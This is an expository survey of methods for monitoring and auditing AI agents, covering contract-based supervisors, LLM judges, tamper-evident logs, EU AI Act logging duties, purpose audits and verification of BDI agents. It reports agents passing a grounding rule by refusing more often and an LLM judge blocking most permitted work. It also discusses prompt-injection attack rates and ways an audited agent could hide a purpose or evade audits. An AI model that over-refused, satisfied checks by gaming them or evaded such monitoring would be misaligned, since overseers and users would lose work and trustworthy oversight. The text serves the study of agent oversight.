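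Temporal rules can also test whether an answer came from the agent's tools. Three models had to find functions and classes in public software projects, and a rule required every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. With ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs, but none of those answers satisfied the rule. The model may have been recalling the projects from its training. With stricter instructions, more runs satisfied the rule, but mostly because the models refused to answer more often. A refusal satisfies the rule because it contains no names to check.

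### Contracts between an agent and its surroundings

An agent can also go wrong because another system gave it bad information. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, a supervisor that separates such cases from misconduct. Each of its contracts has two parts, an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. The agent breaks the contract if

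assumption ∧ ¬guarantee

If the service supplied an invalid authorisation, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption and doesn't blame the agent for the refund. It can apply the same contract to a live agent or to a finished log. At the end of a live session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending duties, such as confirming a refund, and counts any that the agent still doesn't fulfil as broken. It also checks a set of contracts for conflicts before using them.

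Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks, some allowed and some forbidden by the written procedure. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
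| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second language model was as safe as ContrAgent, but it also blocked most of the permitted work. When the agent was a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

The same contracts did less well on recorded SOPBench runs. They caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models, and they flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs for 19 of those models. Xiao and colleagues found that the contracts missed unsafe runs because they lacked the relevant rules, and rarely because the log was misread.

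Two of their other tests use the same collections as Kekatos and colleagues, with much better results. On AgentDojo, ContrAgent would have cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% in replayed runs of 22 models, with 0.8% false positives. But the contracts' lists of legitimate recipients and other targets were based on each task's reference solution, and someone deploying an agent would rarely have such a list in advance.

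On R-Judge, ContrAgent detected 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct. Its rules came from R-Judge's own list of risks, and they can match patterns in text as well as types of tool call. This suggests that the 23.6% reached by the five general rules reflects the limits of those rules rather than of monitoring in general. The result doesn't show how ContrAgent's rules would perform on risks outside the list.

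A strict monitor can also make trivial breaches look serious. In τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, Claude 3.7 solved between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required that no attempt break a rule, the figure dropped to zero in all three domains. Almost every successful run had broken the rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%, so in one domain it had caused nearly all of the drop.

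Two of the three authors list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, a company whose open-source software ContrAgent grew out of.

### A language model as the judge

Some norms can't be usefully expressed as a formula. Applying a ban on deceptive advertising, for example, requires judging what an advertisement means and whether it is true. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, give such norms to a language model in plain English. In their simulations, agents market products on social media, compete as chatbots, or fish in a shared lake, and they can report one another for breaking the norms. When an agent is reported, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, receives the norms, the agent's actions over the last three rounds and the reason for the report. It outputs 0, 0.5 or 1, and an agent that scores 1 is removed from the simulation.

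A formal monitor needs an exact rule but always gives the same verdict on the same log, while the language model can apply a vague norm to ordinary text without that guarantee. In the simulations, Ye and Steinhardt scored each method on how well it removed violators rather than innocent agents, with 1 meaning no better than chance. Using the model to check reports scored higher than removing every reported agent in 11 of 12 settings, but its scores varied from 5.07 down to 0.92, slightly worse than chance.

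Ye and Steinhardt used a second judge, GPT-5 mini, to decide which agents had really broken the norms. It agreed with a more expensive language model in 81% to 89% of cases. GPT-5 mini read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, so this figure doesn't apply to the small model, which saw only actions. Agreement between two language models also doesn't show that people would agree with them.

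The two approaches could work together. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ContrAgent needs a separate check for harmful content, and their SOPBench results suggest using exact rules for anything a tool call can settle.

### Protecting the log from changes

An accurate verdict is of little use if somebody can rewrite the log. In the hospital example, moving P's consent from event 4 to event 2 would turn a likely violation into apparent compliance. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose a record that would reveal such a change. A component called the recorder signs each event with a secret key, and each event includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short code calculated from its contents:

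previous(eᵢ) = H(eᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the event in position i, and H is the hash function. If someone alters event 3, its hash no longer matches the one stored in event 4. They could rewrite event 4 and everything after it, but they can't sign the new versions without the recorder's key.

Before certifying a run, a program checks that:

1. the agent had a valid authorisation when the run began
2. a gateway had approved every action that had an effect
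3. no effect followed from an action that the gateway had refused
4. the chain of hashes and signatures is intact
5. the recorded inputs and settings are consistent, so that somebody can replay the run

Rhodes and Kang prove that a false record can pass these checks only if somebody breaks the cryptography or one of several practical assumptions fails. One assumption is that the log is complete, because signatures cannot reveal an unrecorded event. They support this assumption by giving only one component the credentials to make changes, so the agent cannot bypass the recorder. Signatures also don't make an entry true, so the hospital agent's label "purpose: treatment" could be false even if it is signed.

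In a preliminary test, a prototype of the method added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4% to the running time of larger batches. These figures come from the method's two authors, who both work for the company AlphaBitCore.

### What Article 12 of the European AI Act requires

For some agents, keeping a log will become a legal duty in the European Union. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. An agent that screens job applications would normally count as high-risk, while many office assistants would not. The log must capture events that are relevant to three purposes:

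- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider to monitor the system after its release
- helping the organisation that uses the system to monitor its operation

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not specifically require logs to include approvals, recipients or signatures. A provider could therefore meet the requirement with a log too sparse for checking many of the rules in this section. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

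The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

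## Can a log show what an action was for?

The only indication in the hospital's log of why the agent sent P's record is a label that the agent wrote itself. An auditor may still learn something about the purpose from what the agent did. If a doctor orders a scan that could not help the patient, the doctor did not order it for treatment, even if the form lists treatment as the purpose. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) turns this kind of reasoning into a definition of purpose and a method for auditing logs. Its examples involve people and companies, but the method applies to anything that plans its actions.

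Earlier methods mostly relied on labels. Some attached purposes to job roles, so that a physician could open any record meant for treatment. Others listed the sequences of steps that counted as treatment, or flagged requests that looked unlike earlier ones with the same stated purpose. Tschantz and colleagues object that none of these methods explains how to decide which purpose a role or a sequence serves. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) also criticises treating purposes as names with no defined meaning. Its own method checks whether a user may act on certain data for a given purpose and whether that purpose can be achieved, so somebody still has to name the purpose first.

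### An action as part of a plan

Tschantz and colleagues define an action as being for a purpose if the agent chose it while planning to achieve that purpose, whether or not the plan succeeds. For example, a doctor who orders a test in the hope of a diagnosis is doing so for treatment, even if the test shows nothing.

An action can also be for a purpose without being necessary to it. Suppose a doctor can reach a diagnosis by ordering an MRI scan or by sending the record to a specialist. Neither step is necessary, because the other would do, but whichever one the doctor chooses is for the diagnosis. The definition excludes redundant actions. An action is redundant if the agent could have left it out, kept the rest of the sequence the same, and served the purpose just as well. If an X-ray already shows what is wrong, sending it to a specialist is redundant, unless a second opinion would improve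 the diagnosis.

To make this exact, Tschantz and colleagues describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- the states that the surroundings can be in
- the actions that the agent can take
- the chance t(s, a)(s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes

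The reward measures how well an action serves one particular purpose, so treatment and profit have different rewards in the same surroundings. A plan σ picks one action for every state. Its value in a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. A plan is optimal for a purpose if no other plan has a higher value in any state.

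### The physician with a private practice

Tschantz and colleagues' main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice. The physician takes a patient's X-ray and sends the record to the practice, which uses a new technique to extract information from X-rays. The rules allow such a referral only for treatment, but the physician also profits from it, so an auditor decides to investigate.

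The auditor builds the following model, in which a diagnosis is worth 12 for the purpose of treatment and everything else is worth nothing:

| State | Action | What happens | Reward for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: the patient arrives | Take an X-ray | It is clear (s2) with probability 0.9 and unclear (s4) with probability 0.1 | 0 |
| s2: the X-ray is clear | Diagnose | The case ends (s6) | 12 |
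| s2: the X-ray is clear | Send the record | The practice receives it (s3) | 0 |
| s3: the practice has a clear X-ray | Diagnose | The case ends (s6) | 12 |
| s4: the X-ray is unclear | Send the record | The practice's test works (s5) with probability 0.8; otherwise the case ends without a diagnosis (s6) | 0 |
| s5: the test has worked | Diagnose | The case ends (s6) | 12 |

The physician can also stop in any state, which earns nothing and is final.

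Tschantz and colleagues leave the discount factor open, so this example uses γ = 0.9. If the X-ray is clear and the physician diagnoses at once, the diagnosis comes one step after the start and is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces its value to 0.9² × 12 = 9.72. The needless referral therefore can't be part of an optimal plan for treatment. This holds for any discount factor below 1, because the referral delays the diagnosis without improving it.

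Discounting doesn't rule out a needless action that comes after the last reward. If the physician makes the diagnosis and then sends the record to the practice, sending it delays nothing, and the plan has the same value as one without that step. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. If two optimal plans take the same steps but one stops sooner, the longer plan is redundant, and its extra actions are not for the purpose. They prove that every model has at least one optimal plan without redundant actions.

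### Comparing a log with a plan

The audit compares two sets of runs:

- behaviours(p) contains every run, finished or not, that an agent could produce by following an optimal, non-redundant plan for purpose p. One plan can produce several runs, because chance affects what happens.
- candidates(ℓ) contains every run that could have left the log ℓ. If the log records everything, there is only one.

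The auditor then checks whether any run belongs to both sets. What the answer means depends on the kind of restriction:

| Restriction | No run in both sets | At least one run in both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Only for p | Breach | Undecided |
| Not for p | Compliance | Undecided |

If no run belongs to both sets, an agent planning for purpose p would not have produced this log. The agent has then broken a rule such as "only for treatment" if p is treatment, or followed a rule such as "not for profit" if p is profit.

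An algorithm from Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, performs this comparison for a log that records every state and action. (The 2011 report printed a different procedure, which would miss the needless referral.) The algorithm works as follows:

1. It checks that the run is possible in the model. Each state must be able to follow from the one before, and the agent must take the same action whenever it is in the same state.
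2. It calculates V*(s), the highest value that any plan can achieve from each state.
3. For each recorded action, it calculates Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ t(s, a)(s′) · V*(s′). This is the value of taking that action and then continuing as well as possible. If it is lower than V*(s), a better action was available, so the recorded one belongs to no optimal plan.
4. If Q*(s, a) is zero or less and the action is not "stop", the action is redundant, because stopping would have been at least as good.

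If the run fails any of these checks, it is not in behaviours(p). Tschantz and colleagues prove that the algorithm always gives the right answer for the model it receives.

Three runs of the physician example show how the checks work. The values here count from the referral, so they are higher than the 10.8 and 9.72 above, which count from the patient's arrival.

| Run | Value of the referral, Q* | Best possible value, V* | Verdict on "only for treatment" |
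|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray, send, diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 12 | Breach, because a better action was available |
| Clear X-ray, diagnose, send | 0 | 0 | Breach, because the referral was redundant |
| Unclear X-ray, send, diagnose | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | 8.64 | Undecided |

The auditor needs to know more than what the physician did. A log that lists only "X-ray, send, diagnose" could come from a patient with a clear X-ray or an unclear one. The run with the unclear X-ray is consistent with treatment, so the audit is undecided even if the X-ray was clear. Such a log is insufficient by Ferrando's condition. The hospital could record whether the X-ray was clear, but the physician normally writes that down and could hide the breach by falsely noting "unclear". An auditor would do better to have another radiologist look at the image.

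### Treatment or profit?

When the X-ray is unclear, a physician who cares only about treatment sends the record, and so does one who cares only about profit. In the profit version of the model, each referral from s2 or s4 earns 9 and nothing else earns anything.

Tschantz and colleagues go further and claim that a plan to refer the patient if the X-ray is unclear and diagnose at once if it is clear is optimal for both purposes. This is false under their own rewards. With γ at 0.9, that plan earns an expected profit of 0.9 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.81 per patient, while referring every patient earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A profit-seeker would therefore refer the patients with clear X-rays too. The claim also appears in both versions of the 2012 paper.

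The two purposes share the first steps of one run, in which the physician takes an X-ray, finds it unclear and sends the record. An auditor who sees only these steps cannot tell which purpose the physician had.

The rest of the run causes a different problem. Once the physician has sent the record, there is no more profit to make, so the diagnosis is redundant for profit and the full run lies outside behaviours(profit). An auditor applying the rule for "not for profit" would therefore clear any physician who went on to diagnose the patient, even one who had referred a patient with a clear X-ray. From the same log, the auditor would also conclude that that physician's actions were not for treatment. More likely, the physician wanted the fee and also did the job. The auditor can avoid this result by ending the log at the referral, but has to know which action is suspicious.

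Contrary to the claim, no single plan is optimal for both purposes, so an auditor could probably identify a profit-seeking physician from a few cases. If one plan were optimal for both, watching any number of patients would reveal nothing about the motive. But a profit-seeker refers everyone, and nine X-rays in ten are clear. The chance that three patients in a row all have unclear X-rays is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

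A physician who expects an audit may behave differently. If every needless referral led to a fine of more than 9, the physician would be better off referring only patients who need a referral. The pattern of referrals would then match an honest physician's exactly, so the auditor could not tell the two apart by examining more cases.

### Why compliance is harder to prove than a breach

An auditor can sometimes prove that an action was not for treatment, but it is much harder to prove that it was only for treatment. Even if every run in candidates(ℓ) also belongs to behaviours(treatment), another purpose may explain the log equally well. To prove compliance, the auditor would have to rule out every other purpose the agent might have had, which Tschantz and colleagues consider practically impossible in any realistic case.

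For "not for profit", the reverse is true. The auditor can sometimes prove that the agent complied by showing that a profit-seeker would have acted differently. But the auditor can't prove a breach, because actions that serve profit may also serve a legitimate purpose. Tschantz and colleagues suggest investigating only the logs that are consistent with seeking profit but not with treatment.

A purpose restriction can stay undecided even when the run is over and the log contains every action and every state. This limit therefore differs from the one on safety properties, which arises because the log might continue.

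Both outcomes are possible with the hospital's agent. If a second opinion could improve P's care, sending the record to C belongs to a good plan for treatment, but also to a good plan for recruiting patients to a drug trial, so the audit is undecided. If P's treatment had already ended and C's opinion could no longer change anything, sending the record was not for treatment, even with the label "purpose: treatment".

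Tschantz and colleagues reply that the inability to prove compliance matters little. If every candidate run is consistent with treatment, the agent has at least behaved as if it had complied, and at worst it is doing "the right things even if for the wrong reasons".

This is a good reply when only the actions matter. A patient with an unclear X-ray gets the same referral, with the same chance of a diagnosis, whatever the physician's motive. But the reply depends on the log ruling out every other kind of run. If the log doesn't record whether the X-ray was clear, the audit may be unable to reach a verdict even though the physician did something that no one planning for treatment would do.

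The reply also covers only past actions. A profit-seeking physician who refers the right patients for fear of a fine will start referring everyone once the audits stop. In the hospital example, the same four log entries may be followed by C giving an opinion or by C contacting P about a trial, depending on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to give the agent access to more records therefore has reason to care about its purpose, even if it has done nothing wrong so far.

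### Do people understand "purpose" this way?

A definition based on plans is of little use if the people who write and read privacy policies mean something else by "purpose". In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, the conference version of the 2012 paper, Tschantz, Datta and Wing tested the plan-based definition against a rival, under which an action is for a purpose if it furthers that purpose.

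They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read four short stories about a case worker who shares a patient's record with an outside specialist. The hospital's policy allows this only for the purpose of treating the patient. The stories differed in what the case worker's plan was solely meant to achieve and in whether the specialist succeeded. Of the 207 people who completed the questionnaire, they excluded 20 who got more than one of the simple comprehension questions wrong, leaving 187.

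| Goal of the plan | Treatment | "The case worker obeyed the policy" | "The case worker did not obey it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| To treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% |
| To reduce the hospital's costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| To reduce the hospital's costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

The goal mattered far more than the outcome. Changing the goal moved the share of people who saw compliance by more than 70 percentage points, compared with 2 to 7 points for changing the outcome. The answers to the third story are the clearest evidence of this, because the record did help the patient and most people still thought the case worker had broken the policy.

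Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that the stories mention plans explicitly, which may have led participants to think in those terms. The stories also gave each case worker a single goal, so the results don't show what people think of someone who wants both to treat the patient and to save money. And every participant was told the plan, which an auditor with a log doesn't know. The results support the definition of purpose but don't show that an auditor can detect a purpose.

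### Using information for a purpose

Many policies restrict what an organisation may use a fact for, and using a fact is harder to observe than sending a record. Tschantz, Datta and Wing extended the method to such rules in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013). In their example, an advertising network promises not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. Its database returns gender along with other details, so a log of database queries doesn't show whether the network used the visitor's gender.

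The extended model is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent doesn't see the state directly but uses observations to update its beliefs about it. An agent that ignores gender treats observations that differ only in gender as the same. The auditor works out the best plan under that restriction and compares it with the log.

The network can show one of three advertisements:

| Advertisement | Value if the visitor is a woman | Value if the visitor is a man |
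|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |

Half of the visitors are women. If the database usually contains the visitor's gender, a network that is free to use it will look it up and show advertisement 1 or 3. The lookup takes a step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 this is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. For a network that ignores gender, advertisements 1 and 3 are each worth 6 on average, so it shows everyone advertisement 2, which is worth 7. If the log contains a lookup followed by advertisement 1, the audit reports a breach.

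A log that shows only advertisement 2 is consistent with the promise, but it is also consistent with a network that knew the visitor's gender and chose advertisement 2 because the advertiser paid a kickback. Tschantz and colleagues therefore give two definitions of compliance. Under the cognitive definition, the agent complies if it ignored the prohibited information when choosing its plan. Under the behaviourist definition, which formalises their earlier reply, it complies if its actions match some optimal plan that ignores the information. An auditor who can solve the model exactly can use a log to determine whether the agent met the behaviourist definition, but no log can prove that it met the cognitive one.

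The weaker standard leaves a loophole. Suppose advertisement 2 comes in two equally good versions, and the network has to look up every visitor before showing anything. It could show one version to women and the other to men. Each visitor's log would match an optimal plan that ignores gender, yet the network would be using gender to decide. This doesn't improve the marketing, so the network must be doing it for another purpose, such as revealing visitors' gender to someone who knows which version means what.

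An auditor can find this pattern by comparing how the network treats women and men, as with the job applicants in the section on which norms a log can decide. Tschantz and colleagues also suggest making the lookup optional and costly. A network that gains nothing from knowing the gender would then have no marketing reason to look it up.

### What a failed audit can mean

In the 2013 paper, Tschantz and colleagues list four explanations for a log that fails the audit. The agent may have pursued some other purpose, used information it should have ignored, worked from a different model of its surroundings, or failed to find the best plan. An honest agent can easily have a different model or plan badly, so the case for a breach depends on how good the auditor's reasons are for ruling out those two explanations.

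The auditor has to supply a model of the agent's surroundings, including every probability and reward, and small changes to it can reverse a verdict. In the physician example, a second opinion never improves a diagnosis. Suppose instead that it raises the diagnosis's value from 12 to 13 when the X-ray is clear. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the referral is worth 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, which is still less than 12, so it remains a breach. With γ at 0.99, it is worth 12.87, and an immediate diagnosis would fail the audit instead. The log doesn't show which discount factor is right. A physician who honestly overestimates the value of a second opinion would also look guilty. Tschantz and colleagues suggest learning models from the behaviour of many agents, or requiring the agent to hand over its own model so that the auditor can check whether it is consistent with the agent's actions.

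The method treats any action that falls short of the best plan for a purpose as having some other purpose. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is unrealistic for people, and learned agents are not optimal planners either. As a result, honest mistakes look like breaches of an "only for" rule, and an agent that pursues a forbidden purpose badly appears to comply with a "not for" rule. For these cases, Tschantz and colleagues suggest looking more closely at actions that serve the forbidden purpose to some degree but are not optimal for any allowed one.

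An example from Tschantz and colleagues shows how strict their standard is. Some regional organisations in the United States store medical records for a whole area, and the example concerns whether a physician may read the record of someone who might one day become a patient. Reading it would help with that patient only, while an hour spent on the medical literature would help with all patients. Tschantz and colleagues ran their program on 33 versions of this problem. If the person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the physician's next patient, reading counts as treatment in the typical case only if it improves that person's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. As guidance, this supports a sensible policy of reading only the records of people who are likely to become patients. But an auditor who applied the standard to a log would accuse a physician of a breach for choosing the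 less useful way to prepare.

The requirement that an agent always take the same action in the same state could cause further false alarms for agents based on language models. If a tool call fails and changes nothing, the agent may sensibly try a different tool. Unless the failed attempt counts as a new state in the formal model, the algorithm will report that no plan could have produced this run, which is treated as a breach of an "only for" rule.

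The calculations also grow quickly. When the physician in the records example could remember two past actions, the model had 1,088 states and an audit took at most 27 seconds on a small laptop of the time. With three past actions, it had 16,250 states and an audit took between 4 and 70 minutes. The program saves time by approximating the values. It allows for the possible error, so it never reports a breach that the exact algorithm would reject, but it can't detect actions that are merely redundant, such as the referral after the diagnosis.

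**A single purpose.** People often act for several purposes at once. The 2011 report describes a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. He would rather drive than fly, but he has no time to drive to both cities, so he flies to both. Had he cared only about the lecture, he would have driven to Washington. Had he cared only about the meeting, he would have driven to New York. Each flight therefore depends on both purposes, which suggests that the conference should pay for part of his flight to New York. Tschantz and colleagues find this conclusion counterintuitive and leave the problem unsolved. (Their numbers also need adjusting. They value a drive at 2 and a flight at 1, so two flights are worth no more than one drive. The story works if a flight is worth 1.5.)

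The method works better when an agent considers its purposes one after the other. Suppose a company renames its games website for marketing reasons and then has to tell its users, including children, about the new address. Its policy forbids contacting children for marketing. Tschantz and colleagues think the company has complied, because it sent the message for customer service. On this view, an action is for the purpose the agent had in mind when choosing it. By the same reasoning, a company could comply even if it arranged its earlier decisions so that an otherwise forbidden message became necessary for an innocent reason.

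A policy might say that an organisation may use medical records only for treatment. The organisation can comply by using them for treatment, or by pursuing another purpose, such as staff training, without using them. To check the second possibility, the auditor needs a model of every purpose the organisation might have had. Tschantz and colleagues think the list of possible purposes may be short enough in healthcare, where it might consist of treatment, billing, research and training. A general-purpose agent that handles email, payments and files has no such list. An auditor with enough authority can require the agent to state its purpose and then check whether the recorded actions fit it, but a false answer may fit them as well as a true one.

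## What changes when the agent's goals are written in its program?

If an agent's program stores its purpose where a verifier can read it, an auditor doesn't have to infer that purpose from the agent's actions or take the agent's word for it. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents work this way. The 2025 survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* traces the design to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who viewed people as planning agents.

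A BDI agent's beliefs are the information it has about itself and its surroundings, and this information may be incomplete or wrong (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*). Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. All three are data in a program, so "the robot believes that the path is clear" means only that "the path is clear" is in a stored list or follows from what is in it.

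### How a BDI agent chooses an action

A programmer gives the agent a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, such as a new goal or belief, a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a body, which lists the steps to take. The agent then repeats a fixed cycle. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, describe the cycle of their own design, LISA:

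1. The agent updates its beliefs from sensor readings, messages and notes that it made earlier.
2. It lists the changes in its beliefs as events.
3. It finds the plans whose trigger matches an event and whose guard is true.
4. It selects one plan for each event and adds it to its intentions.
5. It carries out the next step of every plan it has adopted.

Jason, the system from which LISA developed, handles only one event and one action per cycle.

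Dennis and colleagues illustrate BDI programming with two robots after an earthquake. One searches the rubble for a buried person and sends the location to the other, which digs the person out. The message gives the lifting robot a new belief about where the person is, and this belief triggers the goal "free the person". Four plans serve that goal:

| What the robot believes | What it does |
|---|---|
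| The person is at a square that the robot has not reached | Moves there and records that it has arrived |
| It is at the square, but it has no belief that the rubble is clear | Lifts rubble |
| The rubble is clear | Lifts the person |
| It has the person | Records that the person is free |

We can tell why this robot lifts rubble by reading its program, which lists its goals. The only plan that includes lifting rubble serves one of those goals.

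### Checking choices against beliefs

Dennis and colleagues check such programs with AJPF, a model checker that runs the agent's actual code. It can return to any point where a run could have gone differently and try the alternatives, until it has covered every possible run. Its formulas add five operators to temporal logic:

| Operator | True if |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
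| G f | f is one of the agent's goals |
| I f | f is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| A f | The last action that changed the surroundings was this agent's action f |
| P f | f, something that the agent could perceive, is true in its real or simulated surroundings (P stands for "percept" here, not for the patient) |

Garg and colleagues had to leave "believes" to human judgement because a log of messages doesn't show what anyone believes. For a BDI agent, a program can evaluate "believes" and "intends" as easily as any other condition.

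These operators also change what the verifier tries to prove. The usual safety property is □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". Proving this for a robot in a collapsed building would require an accurate model of the building, and Dennis and colleagues argue that such a model would hide its assumptions in code that few people read. They instead check □B¬bad, which concerns only the agent's beliefs. The formula requires the agent to believe at all times that nothing bad is happening. This is stricter than their reading of it, "the agent never believes that something bad happens", because an agent with no belief either way would satisfy that reading but violate the formula.

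For example, Dennis and colleagues proved □(A accelerate → B safe) for an adaptive cruise control. The formula means that the car accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Other researchers had already used the prover KeYmaera to show which distances prevent a collision. Together, the two results support the conclusion that a real car will accelerate only at such a distance, provided the software calculates "safe" correctly.

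### What can be proved about the rescue

The model checker, AJPF, has no model of the building, so it supplies the robots' perceptions at random. Each time the searching robot checks its sensors, it may or may not see a person, and AJPF explores both possibilities. Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever this robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

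For the lifting robot, they proved:

B human → ◇(I free ∨ B free)

If the robot believes that a person is at a certain place, it will eventually either intend to free the person or believe that the person is free. This result about the robot's purpose holds for any sequence of perceptions that the model checker can supply.

AJPF could not prove that the lifting robot will ever believe the person is free. The robot keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear, and in some of the runs that AJPF explores, they never do. The proof needed an added assumption that whenever the robot intends to free the person, it will eventually believe that the rubble is clear. With this assumption, a message from the searching robot does lead the lifting robot to believe that the person is free.

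That is still only a belief, because the program records that the robot has arrived at a square as soon as it gives the command to move. If the wheels slip, the robot will believe it is beside the person and start lifting rubble somewhere else.

Proving something about the world, and not just about an agent's beliefs, requires assumptions about the world. Dennis and colleagues show this for the searching robot on a grid of nine squares. They use AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. If its sensors and motors also work correctly and the person stays still, the robot will find the person. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

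### The cost of covering every case

Dennis and colleagues report running times for a program that steers a satellite into formation and switches fuel lines when a thruster fails, but not for the rescue robots. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) give times for three warehouse robots that carry goods from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. They wrote the robots' program in vGOAL, a language for agents with explicit goals, and translated it into a model for NuSMV, a faster model checker.

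| System | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no thruster can fail | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Satellite, one thruster can fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Satellite, any of three thrusters can fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Warehouse, one delivery per robot | 1,799 | 1.5 minutes |
| Warehouse, three deliveries per robot | 45,743 | 7 hours 21 minutes |

The two teams used different computers and checked different properties, so the satellite and warehouse times can't be compared. Within each system, though, adding a few possibilities makes the checking task much larger. Checking time also depends on the tool. Yang and Holvoet cite an earlier test in which one property took 65 seconds to check in the model checker SPIN and nine hours in AJPF.

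They also offer a shortcut that splits the largest warehouse problem into 11 smaller ones and takes about 25 minutes in total. Any error it finds shows that the full program is faulty, but they do not prove that a clean result means the full program is correct.

The effort can reveal problems that testing missed. Engineers had already tested the satellite program in simulation and on physical equipment when AJPF exposed cases the program did not handle, such as another fault report from a repaired thruster. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

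A theorem prover can avoid the search through states. *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (Jensen, 2022) uses the theorem prover Isabelle to formalise GOAL, the language on which vGOAL is based. The agent's state consists of a list of beliefs and a list of goals. The beliefs must be consistent, and each goal must be achievable and not yet believed to be achieved. The example agent must fetch a block using five actions, such as "go to the room" and "pick up". The proof divides the job into five steps and shows that each leads to the next, assuming that every action keeps getting a turn.

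Jensen's framework takes about 2,400 lines and the example another 1,100, which is long for an agent that only fetches one block. The framework covers only single agents and uses a logic without variables. The example is a simplified version of a real program, and Isabelle did not check the translation, whereas AJPF runs the code itself. As with the lifting robot, the conclusion is only about what the agent believes. Jensen proves that the agent comes to believe it has collected the block, but assumes that putting the block down in the right place produces this belief.

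### A purpose restriction as a formula

Suppose the hospital's agent were a BDI program with "treat P" and "recruit P for the trial" as possible goals. The rule "send records only for treatment" could then become:

□(A send → I treat)

This comes close to checking why the agent sent the record, which no log of actions could show, but it has a gap. The formula requires the agent to intend to treat P when it sends the record, without requiring the sending to be part of that intention. An agent that intends both to treat and to recruit could send the record as a step in its recruitment plan and still satisfy the formula. A stricter version could forbid sending while the agent intends to recruit, or the program could record which plan each action came from.

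The names of goals need checking too, because a programmer could write a plan for "treat P" that sends records to a drug company. A verifier can check for this by reading the plan, since the agent will do only what its plans contain.

### The doctrine of double effect

Some norms depend on intentions in a more complicated way. Under the doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle for actions that do both good and harm, harm may be permissible as a side effect but not as a means or an end. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned it into conditions for a theorem prover:

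| Condition | Mental state it refers to | How the prover tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is not forbidden | None | It finds no proof that the action is forbidden |
| 2. The good outweighs the harm by more than a set amount | None | It adds up the values of the effects |
| 3a. The agent intends only the good effects | Intention | It proves that the agent intends at least one good effect |
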